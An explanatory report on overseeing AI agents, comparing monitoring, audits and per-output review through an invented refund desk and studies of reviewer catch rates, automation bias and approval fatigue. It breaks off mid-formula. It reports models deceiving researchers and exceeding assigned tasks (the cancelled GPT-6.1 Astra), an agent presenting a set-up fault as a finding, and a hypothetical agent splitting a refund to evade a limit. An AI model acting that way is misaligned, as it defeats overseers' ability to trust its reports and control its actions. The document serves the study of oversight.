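# Overseeing AI agents that act at scale: monitoring or review of every output

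## What it means to monitor an agent instead of reviewing each output

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages, paying out money, editing records or deleting files, whereas a chatbot only answers. An agent doing routine office work can handle thousands of cases a day, far more than the people responsible for the work can comfortably read, so they have to decide how much of it to look at.

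People overseeing an AI agent can review every output, or they can monitor the agent instead, which means agreeing on the task carefully beforehand, letting the agent run, watching for alarms, checking a sample of its outputs and keeping a way to stop it. Monitoring takes much less work and, under some conditions, is about as safe. Most of the difficulty is in specifying those conditions and finding out whether they hold.

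An output is one finished unit of the agent's work, and it may take several actions. A refund decision, for example, may involve looking up an order, issuing a payment and writing to the customer. A batch is all the outputs an agent produces under the same instructions and the same version of the system. Batches matter because one cause, such as a misread rule, can make many outputs wrong in the same way. This report calls that a shared fault.

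A task is pre-aligned when the responsible people have settled its goal, limits and tests of success before the agent starts. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes an engineering version of part of this idea. Designers write the agent's permitted behaviour into a specification, and separate software enforces it during the run, so the design doesn't rely on the agent to restrain itself. The run pauses for a person only at set checkpoints. A pre-aligned task is wider because it also includes the goal, which can be harder to specify than a limit. Software can easily block a payment over $500, but it is harder to write a rule for whether a customer deserves a refund.

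### An invented refund desk

The example used throughout is invented. A retailer's agent decides 10,000 refund requests a day under a written policy. One percent of its decisions are wrong, meaning it refuses a customer who is entitled to a refund under the policy or pays one who isn't. Checking a decision takes a person two minutes and costs $1.50.

That makes 100 wrong decisions a day. Checking all 10,000 takes 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours, which is a full eight-hour day for 42 people. It costs $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year. That is $150 for each error found if the checkers notice all 100, and $300 if they notice half. Few shoe refunds are worth that much. If each mistake cost thousands of dollars, checking everything would be worth the expense.

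The task is a realistic one to give an agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tests agents on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks in which the agent must follow explicit rules, including refund policies. The agents fail in ways familiar from any service desk, such as giving wrong information, breaking a policy or misunderstanding a customer. The 1% error rate, by contrast, is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple.

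### Forms of oversight

In per-output review, a person judges every output. If the review comes before the output takes effect, each refund waits in a queue until someone approves it. A wrong decision then does damage only if the reviewer misses it, but the delay affects every customer, including the 99% whose cases the agent decided correctly.

If the review comes afterwards, refunds are paid immediately and a person reads each decision later, reversing the bad ones where possible. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a study of this kind of review, in which tutors read the logs of students' chats with an AI and gave structured feedback on its answers. The paper predicts that such work will become common because the delay lets oversight scale. Reviewers no longer have to keep pace with the agent, but they have just as much to read. The refund desk still needs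 333 hours of review a day, and a backlog can now grow without any customer complaining about the wait.

People who monitor an agent watch alarms and totals while it runs and can stop it, but they do not judge each output. At the refund desk, one person might watch the share of requests the agent approves, the sum it pays out each hour and the number of complaints. If the agent misreads a rule and refuses twice as many requests, those figures will show it, but they will barely change if it makes a hundred scattered mistakes, some in the customer's favour and some against.

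An audit, which is a careful check of a sample of outputs, at least partly covers that gap by providing an estimate of the error rate of the whole batch. The retailer learns roughly how many customers the agent treated wrongly but cannot identify the ones outside the sample.

Real arrangements mix these forms. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists the points where a person can take part: setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of events, stepping in during the run, inspecting the finished product, and investigating an incident. Each point provides different information and adds its own delay and workload, so knowing only that a human is "involved" reveals very little about the oversight.

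### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Much of the literature describes this choice by where the human stands in relation to the "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in a situation, decides and acts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the term "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, it means the user who must keep an automated system from doing unintended harm. In work on autonomous weapons, it means the person who authorises a consequential action, and in machine learning, someone whose interactions with a system help to train it further. The user of one of today's agents can be all three at once.

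The phrase "human on the loop" was in use in the weapons debate by 2012. Human Rights Watch used it that year in its report *Losing Humanity* to describe robots that select and attack targets by themselves while an operator watches and can override them.

*ProofAgent Harness* (2026) gives the everyday definitions for AI systems in general. A person in the loop intervenes directly in the decision cycle, while a person on the loop monitors the system and intervenes when needed. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* adopts a more precise taxonomy from Baum and Laux, in which a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without them, and on the loop if it would run without them but they can prevent, change or override the result.

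By that test, the clerk who approves refunds before payment is in the loop. A clerk who reads every refund after payment is on the loop, because the money would have gone out anyway. Baum and Laux's terms therefore depend on whether an output waits for a person, not on how many outputs a person reads. Mitchell and colleagues use "in the loop" more widely, for anyone who validates outputs or gives feedback, which would include the second clerk. The rest of the discussion uses the plainer words review, monitoring and audit.

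The interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a shift to humans on the loop. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and then to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. An interviewee in defence surveillance was the exception, because national law there requires human responsibility for lethal decisions however good the technology becomes. These forecasts provide little evidence about safety, since confidence can grow without the error rate falling.

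### When a program checks every action

Software makes the distinction between review and monitoring less clear, because a program can check every action faster than any person could. The retailer might have a program compare each of the 10,000 refund decisions with the price paid, the purchase date and a list of blocked accounts before the payment system acts on it. The program is then reviewing every action, while the person overseeing it sees only what it flags and is therefore monitoring. The retailer could truthfully say that it checks every action even if no person had read a decision all week.

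A gate can miss errors the retailer cares about because it checks actions rather than outputs, and only against the rules its designers thought to write. An agent can look up the right order, pay a sum below the limit and send a courteous email, all of it permitted, and the refund can still be wrong because the customer's photograph shows a coat with a season's wear on it. Replacing the fixed rules with a second AI model widens what the gate can judge, but the two models could both misread the same clause in the same way. With either kind of gate, the person depends on what the program escalates. *ProofAgent Harness* argues that, in testing agents, monitoring scales better than direct intervention but only works if the system surfaces meaningful evidence and warnings.

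### The argument for monitoring

The case for monitoring rests on four premises.

1. The responsible people specified the task well, so that an output which meets the specification is one they would want.
2. Errors are rare.
3. Someone notices errors soon after they happen.
4. Someone can then undo the harm at an acceptable cost.

If all four premises hold, little harm gets past a monitor, and having people review every output would prevent too little additional harm to justify the cost. The following sections test each premise.

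The last three trade off against one another. Suppose the agent misreads a clause about sale goods and wrongly refuses 100 customers a day. If the retailer notices on the first evening, it owes 100 people a payment and an apology, but after thirty days it owes 3,000, and some of them will have started shopping elsewhere. Quick notice can make up for a higher error rate, and easy repair can make up for slow notice. Both have limits, which are reached sooner when actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo the harm with a reasonable amount of money or effort. If an agent asks for permission after it has already taken such an action, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

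The first premise does not trade in this way. Under a badly written policy the agent does what the policy requires, the alarms stay quiet, and an audit against the same policy comes back clean. Reviewers reading every decision would pass them too. (A clerk who reads enough aggrieved letters may start to doubt the policy itself, which is one thing to be said for full reading.)

Mitchell and colleagues are sceptical of both monitoring and output review. They hold that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and they describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. They recommend closer supervision while the agent works, but they also discuss what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decay, so the operator is least ready when they have to step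 in. This threatens the third premise, since a monitor who has seen nothing go wrong for a month is bad at spotting problems. They also concede that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, so they ask developers to add deliberate points of friction, and deployers, the organisations that put agents to work, to train and rotate staff.

Much of their evidence about agents comes from developers supervising coding agents through long, complicated runs. A refund decision is short and can be checked against a written policy, so reviewing outputs should work better there than they suggest. The worry about the idle monitor applies equally to refunds.

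### How often agents still fail

The second premise is the easiest to take for granted because agents have improved so fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures them by time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours a skilled human would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. Even a model with a long time horizon therefore fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length.

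The refund desk is a different sort of work, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why horizons do not transfer to it. A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can safely run alone, and a thousand one-hour problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, the refund desk is a task of a few minutes done 10,000 times. Success on something so short should be far above 50%, but the published horizons don't show how far. METR reports horizons at 50% and 80% reliability but not at 99%, because measuring that would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. At 10,000 decisions a day, the retailer would see 100 wrong decisions a day with 99% reliability and 10 with 99.9%.

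The horizon estimates are also imprecise. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. This hardly changed the doubling time, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

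According to METR's explanation, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the failure was repeatable, which matters more for oversight than the length of any horizon. If refund decisions behave similarly, the desk's 1% may be one kind of request that the agent gets wrong whenever it appears. A monitor is more likely to spot that pattern than a hundred unrelated errors.

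Agents look less capable on paid work than on METR's tasks. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, and human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, as The Decoder reported, but that still left about 84% of the projects below the standard. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has since announced an upgraded model, so the share of failures today is probably lower.

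In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested agents on the regular work of their research organisation, Epoch AI. The leading models met 65% of the criteria by which Epoch would judge an employee, but Epoch would have rejected every task or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test. Someone skimming the write-up would have mistaken a fault in the set-up for a result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a later round, in which none of six models met the employee standard.

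Still, Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Error rates vary this much between tasks within one office. "Most of the time" may fall well short of the 99% assumed for the refund desk. A retailer can get its own figure only by counting errors in its own decisions.

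## Agreeing the task before the agent runs

The first premise of the case for monitoring is that the responsible people specified the task well. To do so they have to settle the goal, the actions and systems open to the agent, the limits on spending and volume, the cases it must hand to a person, and the test for a correct output. For the invented refund desk, the specification might look like this:

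| Part | What the retailer settles |
|---|---|
| Goal | Pay every customer who qualifies under the written refund policy, refuse the others, and give each customer the true reason. |
| Actions and systems | Read orders, delivery records, messages and photographs. Refund the original payment method only. Send one email per decision. Change nothing else. |
| Limits | $500 per order, counting all payments on it. Stop for the day at $500,000 in refunds or 4,000 refusals. |
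| Cases for a person | Orders above $500, any mention of injury or legal action, photographs that contradict the customer's account, and requests that no rule covers or on which two rules conflict. |
| Test for a correct output | A trained clerk with the same file, who has not seen the agent's decision, would make the same decision for the same reason. |

These limits prevent the desk from paying out more than $500,000 in a day. They don't protect customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, so refusals need their own cap.

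The test in the last row is the hardest part to write. The retailer's 1% error rate has no meaning until the retailer chooses a test, because different decisions would count as wrong under a test based on customer satisfaction than under another test.

### Gaps in the agreement

Some gaps in the instructions come from assumptions that the staff never wrote down. Suppose customers have 30 days to ask for a refund, and the clerks have always counted from delivery, but the agent counts from the order date. If 2% of requests fall between the two deadlines, the agent wrongly refuses 200 customers a day, twice as many as the errors from all other causes. A team of clerks new to the rule would probably have read it in different ways, and somebody would have asked which was right, whereas the agent repeats its one reading in every output the rule affects.

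Other gaps come from events nobody foresaw. For example, a postal strike might delay thousands of returned parcels until after the deadline. The agent has to hand over requests that no rule covers, but a rule does cover these parcels, and it leads to a result that nobody at the retailer would want. The hand-over rule doesn't help with the wording of the 30-day deadline either, because an agent that has settled on one reading won't see a gap to report.

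People also change their criteria once they see results. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people working with an agent in a web browser, each on ten set tasks and ten of their own. Participants said they often left out preferences, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent going against them. On the set tasks, an average run had 8.7 steps, of which the person took 1.6. People took some of those steps to correct plain mistakes or get past awkward web pages, so the figure doesn't measure how often a preference surfaced late.

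Those participants could step in at once because they were watching. The retailer might find out what it really wanted only from complaints, after the agent had applied the old criterion to thousands of customers. It would then have to write a new version of the specification, which starts a new batch, and decide whether to reopen the old cases.

### Evidence on approving plans

One possible safeguard is to have someone read the agent's plan before it starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people, who used an agent built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday jobs in a simulated environment, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and setting an alarm. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each job, then turned each step into an action. Three of the six plans had flaws.

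The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One could edit the plan, another could check and correct each action during the run, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The researchers counted a participant's trust as calibrated if the participant trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one.

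Calibrated trust was about 50% in all four groups, so people who could edit the plan were no better at judging it than people who couldn't. Half of the plans were sound, so someone who trusted every plan without reading it would also have scored 50%.

The problem is clearest in the currency task, where the user wanted two transactions but the plan put both into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it failed every time in the groups that couldn't edit the plan, yet 80% to 89% of the people in those groups trusted it. Editing helped a little, and 10% and 13% of participants in the two groups that could edit got a correct result.

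The plan for the bill-payment task also counted as flawed, but the agent got the right result 78% of the time when it worked alone. People who trusted that plan had some reason to, so the 50% figure probably understates how well people judged plans.

Editing made some good plans worse. The alarm plan started with a score of 5 out of 5 and fell to an average of 4.3 in one editing group and 4.8 in the other. The groups that edited the plan got fewer correct results (75% and 82%) than the groups that left it alone (95% and 89%). Participants who edited plans also reported more mental effort and frustration.

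Even with a correct plan, the agent in the travel task tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 6% of unsupervised runs succeeded, compared with 23% when people could correct individual actions. He and colleagues conclude that involving people during the run helped more consistently than involving them in planning, although the benefit was statistically significant only in the travel task.

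GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than today's models, and a current agent would be unlikely to fail because one step contained two transactions. The participants were also crowdworkers doing tasks that weren't their own, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. A retailer's refund manager knows the subject and can justify spending a week on a document that governs 10,000 decisions a day. Still, people in the experiment trusted flawed plans because the plans looked tidy and complete, and better models write plans that look even better. I would therefore not rely much on a manager's approval of a plan that the manager had only read.

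### Signed payment mandates

Whoever approves the task, people may later need to prove what the approval covered. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the company announced in September 2025, creates such a record for purchases that an agent makes while the buyer is away. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the procedure:

1. The buyer approves a set of constraints on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved, and signs them cryptographically. The result is an open mandate.
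2. The agent looks for a purchase that fits. When it finds one, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase with its own key and presents both documents.
3. The merchant checks the order against the constraints, and the company that supplies the payment credentials checks the payment. Both must use deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input.
4. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts. In a dispute, these and the mandates are evidence of what each party saw.

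The constraints can cover merchants, items, payment size, a total budget, dates and how often the agent may buy. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a buyer who wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. An order with both pairs of shoes fails the check, as does one without socks. Before the buyer leaves, the agent must repeat back what it expects to buy, and a merchant who is unsure about the request can ask the buyer to come back and confirm it.

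In another example from the documentation, a buyer wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the price, but version 0.2 has no constraint for "close to the main stage". The buyer would have to list acceptable seats, or a developer would have to define a new constraint and a procedure for evaluating it. Otherwise the agent decides what the phrase means, and the mandate proves only that the buyer authorised two tickets within the budget. Similarly, a signed refund specification could prove that the agent stayed under $500, but not that the coat was unworn.

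Approving a specification amounts to a standing approval of every output that fits it. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns that standing approvals move human judgement to the time when someone grants them. AWS advises companies to tie each approval to a specific command, type of parameter or resource, to keep it revocable, and either to exclude riskier operations or to reconfirm their approval on a schedule. It rules out "wildcard" approvals, which cover every future operation of a given type. By that standard, a company could approve "refund up to $500 to the original card" but not "handle refunds".

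### When the agent leaves a good specification

An agent can also break a sound specification. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks. People had expected the model to be especially good at working without human help.

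Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*). One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI had found Astra better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within scope, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. A newer version can evidently undo an earlier improvement, so a retailer that changes models has to test again.

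Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approved of the decision but objected to a private company making it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's later account of its safety process, describes several layers of protection, so that the company does not rely on a model's good behaviour alone: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when its own staff use a model, and further safeguards after release.

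A deployer can take the same approach. The retailer should have its payment system enforce the limits. It should also take its record of the agent's actions from that system, because an agent that exceeds the limits may misreport what it did.

The two failures need different repairs. If a bad refund meets the specification, the retailer has to rewrite the specification, because an agent that followed it more reliably would still make the mistake. If the refund breaks a clear rule, rewording may not help, and the retailer has to restrict the agent's access or change the model. Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose the agent pays a $620 refund as two payments of $310. If the limit were $500 per payment, the agent would have followed the wording but defeated its purpose. The split does break the limit in the table, which counts all payments on an order.

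### A test run on hard cases

The retailer can find many of the gaps before launch by asking people to apply the specification themselves. One participant in the experiment by He and colleagues wanted to work in a similar way: "plan, test, observe, back to planning".

The retailer might collect 40 hard cases, including old disputes, requests close to a deadline and invented requests where two rules conflict. Several people decide each case alone, using only the written specification, and note the clause they relied on. If they compare answers and disagree, the specification is probably unclear, even if one of them can argue well for their reading. The group then agrees on an answer, rewrites the clause and tests the new wording on new cases, preferably with people who missed the discussion.

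A small group can agree by luck. If 80% of readers would take a clause one way and 20% the other, three people will all give the same answer 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). Adding cases on the same clause may not help much, because someone who reads it the unusual way will tend to do so every time. Adding people helps more, since with ten the chance that they all agree falls to about 11%.

The agent should decide the same cases as the people. If the people agree but the agent differs, it may have ignored a clear rule, or the people may share an assumption that they never wrote down. Experienced clerks would all count the 30 days from delivery and see nothing to discuss. The group should therefore include a new employee who doesn't know the desk's habits and might count from the order date, as the agent did.

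The retailer chose these 40 cases because they were hard, so the agent's score on them is not an estimate of its error rate. An agent that gets 8 of them wrong may do far better on ordinary requests.

If ten people spend ten minutes on each case, the test run takes about 67 hours of their combined time. At the refund desk's rate of $1.50 for two minutes, that costs $3,000, a fifth of the price of checking every decision for one day. The test run would have a good chance of exposing the confusion over the 30-day deadline, but it would miss the postal strike unless somebody thought to include one among the cases.

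## Measuring how many errors per-output review catches

Suppose the retailer has settled its specification and still wants a person to read every refund decision. The value of that reading depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices:

escaped errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them, or 100, wrong. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors, they miss 30 a day; if they catch only 30%, they miss 70. Review takes about 333 hours either way, so the cost of each error found rises from $214 at the higher catch rate to $500 at the lower one. Without any review, an agent that got only 0.3% of its decisions wrong would also let through 30 errors a day.

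The formula leaves out the harm reviewers can do. On an ordinary day they read 9,900 correct decisions, and if they wrongly overturn 1% of those, they create 99 new errors. That is more than the 70 that good reviewers remove. A fuller count of the wrong decisions left after review adds a second term:

outputs × (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs overturned

The catch rate is also an average, which can mislead when errors have a common cause. For example, the agent that counts the 30-day deadline from the order date wrongly refuses 200 customers a day. A clerk who misreads the rule in the same way will pass all of those refusals, while one who reads it correctly may notice the first and warn everybody else. An overall catch rate of 50% could therefore mean that reviewers catch half of every kind of error, or that they catch all of one kind and none of another. The retailer needs a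 separate catch rate for each kind of error it cares about.

### Why review records don't reveal the catch rate

A review log contains the errors reviewers found, but not the ones they missed. If the clerks find 50 wrong decisions in a day, the agent may have made 50 errors and the clerks caught them all, or it may have made 100 and they caught half. To know which, the retailer needs a set of errors identified independently of the clerks' review. It can find these with a slower, more careful check, or plant them to test the clerks.

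Two clerks, Ana and Ben, can also read the same decisions without seeing each other's answers. We can then estimate Ana's catch rate as the share of the errors Ben found that she found too. If Ben finds 50 errors and Ana finds 40 of them, her catch rate is about 80%.

This works only if the two clerks miss different things. Suppose each clerk catches 90% of the day's 50 obvious errors and 10% of its 50 subtle ones. Ana and Ben each find 50 of the 100 errors, and about 41 are the same. The calculation gives Ana a catch rate of 82%, but she caught only half. Two people trained at the same desk will usually find the same errors hard to catch, so the retailer should treat the calculated rate as an upper limit.

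### Catch rates in experiments with agents

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured a catch rate directly. A simulated assistant worked through a day of email, travel and purchases, and 34 people from outside the software industry allowed or refused each of its 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and 5.9% of the actions that the task required.

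At the same rates, reviewers at the refund desk would miss 40 of the day's 100 errors and overturn 584 correct decisions. The comparison is rough because refusing an assistant's action is partly a matter of taste. For example, 88% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't call for but many travellers would welcome. The catch rate rises to about 68% if the phone call is excluded.

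*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, run with Microsoft Research, on how people check a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

The researchers began by watching people use the agent for three jobs at once. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, and check a written log and screenshots of what it did. Even so, one of nine completed pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices were wrong. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. One person said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

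Those failures mix the agent's mistakes with people's, so the researchers next gave participants finished answers, each with one of three kinds of summary, and asked whether the answers were correct. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants in the experiment by He and colleagues made much the same mistake when they trusted flawed plans.

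For the last study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display and compared it with the original display. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. When they correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old, too small a difference to count as a real improvement in a study of this size. But when people missed an error, their confidence in the wrong verdict averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old.

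The new display probably didn't change the catch rate. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The small gain in accuracy came from correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the old display and none with the new one.

The extra confidence may have come from the ticks on the checklist. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a tick. With 12 participants, the estimates for speed and confidence are very uncertain. Still, a retailer that wants to speed up its clerks with a summary of each case should build the summary from the delivery record and the customer's photograph. If the summary comes from the agent's explanation, the clerks will mostly be checking whether the agent's decision is consistent with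 that explanation.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

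| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures don't predict what happens in a hospital, because the suggestions were simulated and a deployed product that was wrong 30% of the time might soon lose its users' trust. But the same people read the same kind of image throughout, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the drop.

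A refund clerk who sees "refuse: returned after deadline" above the file is in the same position as the radiologists. The retailer could hide the agent's decision until the clerk has made one, and then compare the two. The clerk would then be redoing the work, which may take longer than two minutes. But only this form of review matches the retailer's test for a correct output, which is whether a clerk would decide the same way without having seen the agent's answer.

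### Approval fatigue and the 93% figure

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same approval fatigue that worries Mitchell and colleagues. By default, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before running a command or changing a file, and users accept 93% of these prompts.

The 93% acceptance rate alone doesn't show that users have stopped paying attention, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 prompts are for dangerous actions. A perfectly careful user would refuse only those 100 and accept the other 99%. Real users refuse 700, which might include all 100 dangerous actions or none of them, so their catch rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

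Self-reports are better evidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. Sixty-nine percent of all respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

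Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review more closely. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Developers who looked at the exact changes to the code were more careful about several risky types of action, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

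Fatigue also makes past approvals a poor guide to what people want. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that how closely people scrutinized an agent varied with time pressure, trust and the importance of the task. They advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. For the same reason, the retailer can't treat a month of 99.5% approval by clerks as proof that the agent's error rate is 0.5%.

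Supervision can still help. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents on web pages designed to trick visitors, for instance with boxes already ticked, in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. Agents were better at avoiding the tricks when a person supervised them, but supervising narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load.

### When errors are rare

In the experiments with the simulated assistant, the web agent's answers and the mammograms, between about a quarter and two-thirds of the items people judged were bad. At the refund desk, only one in a hundred is bad, and people often miss problems that are rare.

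The classic evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that experiments have also found this effect among radiologists and airport screeners.

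Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. Rarity had no consistent effect on sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else. But it greatly raised the criterion, which is how much evidence a person wants before saying that a target is there.

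A simple model shows why a sensible person might do this. Suppose the clerk feels some level of suspicion about each refund decision. These levels are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for correct decisions and 2 for wrong ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The clerk flags every decision whose suspicion level is above some threshold.

| Threshold | Wrong decisions caught, of 100 | Correct decisions flagged, of 9,900 |
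|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84 | 1,571 |
| 2.0 | 50 | 225 |
| 3.3 | 10 | 5 |

If half of all decisions were wrong, a clerk who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would choose a threshold of 1. If 1% were wrong, the same clerk should choose about 3.3, and would then catch only 10 of every 100 errors. The clerk is as able and attentive as before, but learns to ignore suspicions because nearly all of them turn out to be unfounded.

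The retailer can counteract this by reducing the harm from false flags. If a flag sends the decision to a second clerk instead of reversing it, the 1,571 unnecessary flags add about 52 hours of reading, and the first clerk can keep a low threshold for flagging. Telling clerks to be careful doesn't change the incentive.

Refund clerks may not behave like people searching pictures. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect in experiments that told people after each search whether they had been right. They also describe research on sorting tasks without such feedback, where the effect reversed, and people stretched a category to include more things as examples of it became rare. A clerk judges decisions against a written policy and may never learn the right answer, which seems more like sorting than searching, so the clerk might start flagging borderline decisions that are correct. The visual-search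 results may also be inflated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign that researchers left weak results unpublished.

The share of errors that reviewers catch may depend on how rare each kind of error is, as well as on how rare errors are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players in a simulated airport screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The refund desk's 1% could be one common mistake or twenty unusual ones, and the unusual ones would probably be harder to catch.

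Obvious remedies have worked poorly. Wolfe and colleagues also tried having two people search together and forcing people to slow down, among other changes. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only thing that helped was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people got feedback, but this also caused more false alarms.

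Suppose a retailer's agent improves and its error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the clerks' catch rate falls from 70% to 40% because they rarely see an error. Thirty errors a day still escape, and the retailer pays the same $15,000 for a review that now corrects 20 errors instead of 70.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If attention runs out, asking a person about every action could be less safe than asking about some of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation to explore this. A program called a guard scores each action by a coding agent for risk. It lets low-scoring actions run and sends the others to a reviewer, whose reliability depends on how many actions the reviewer has already handled:

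r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

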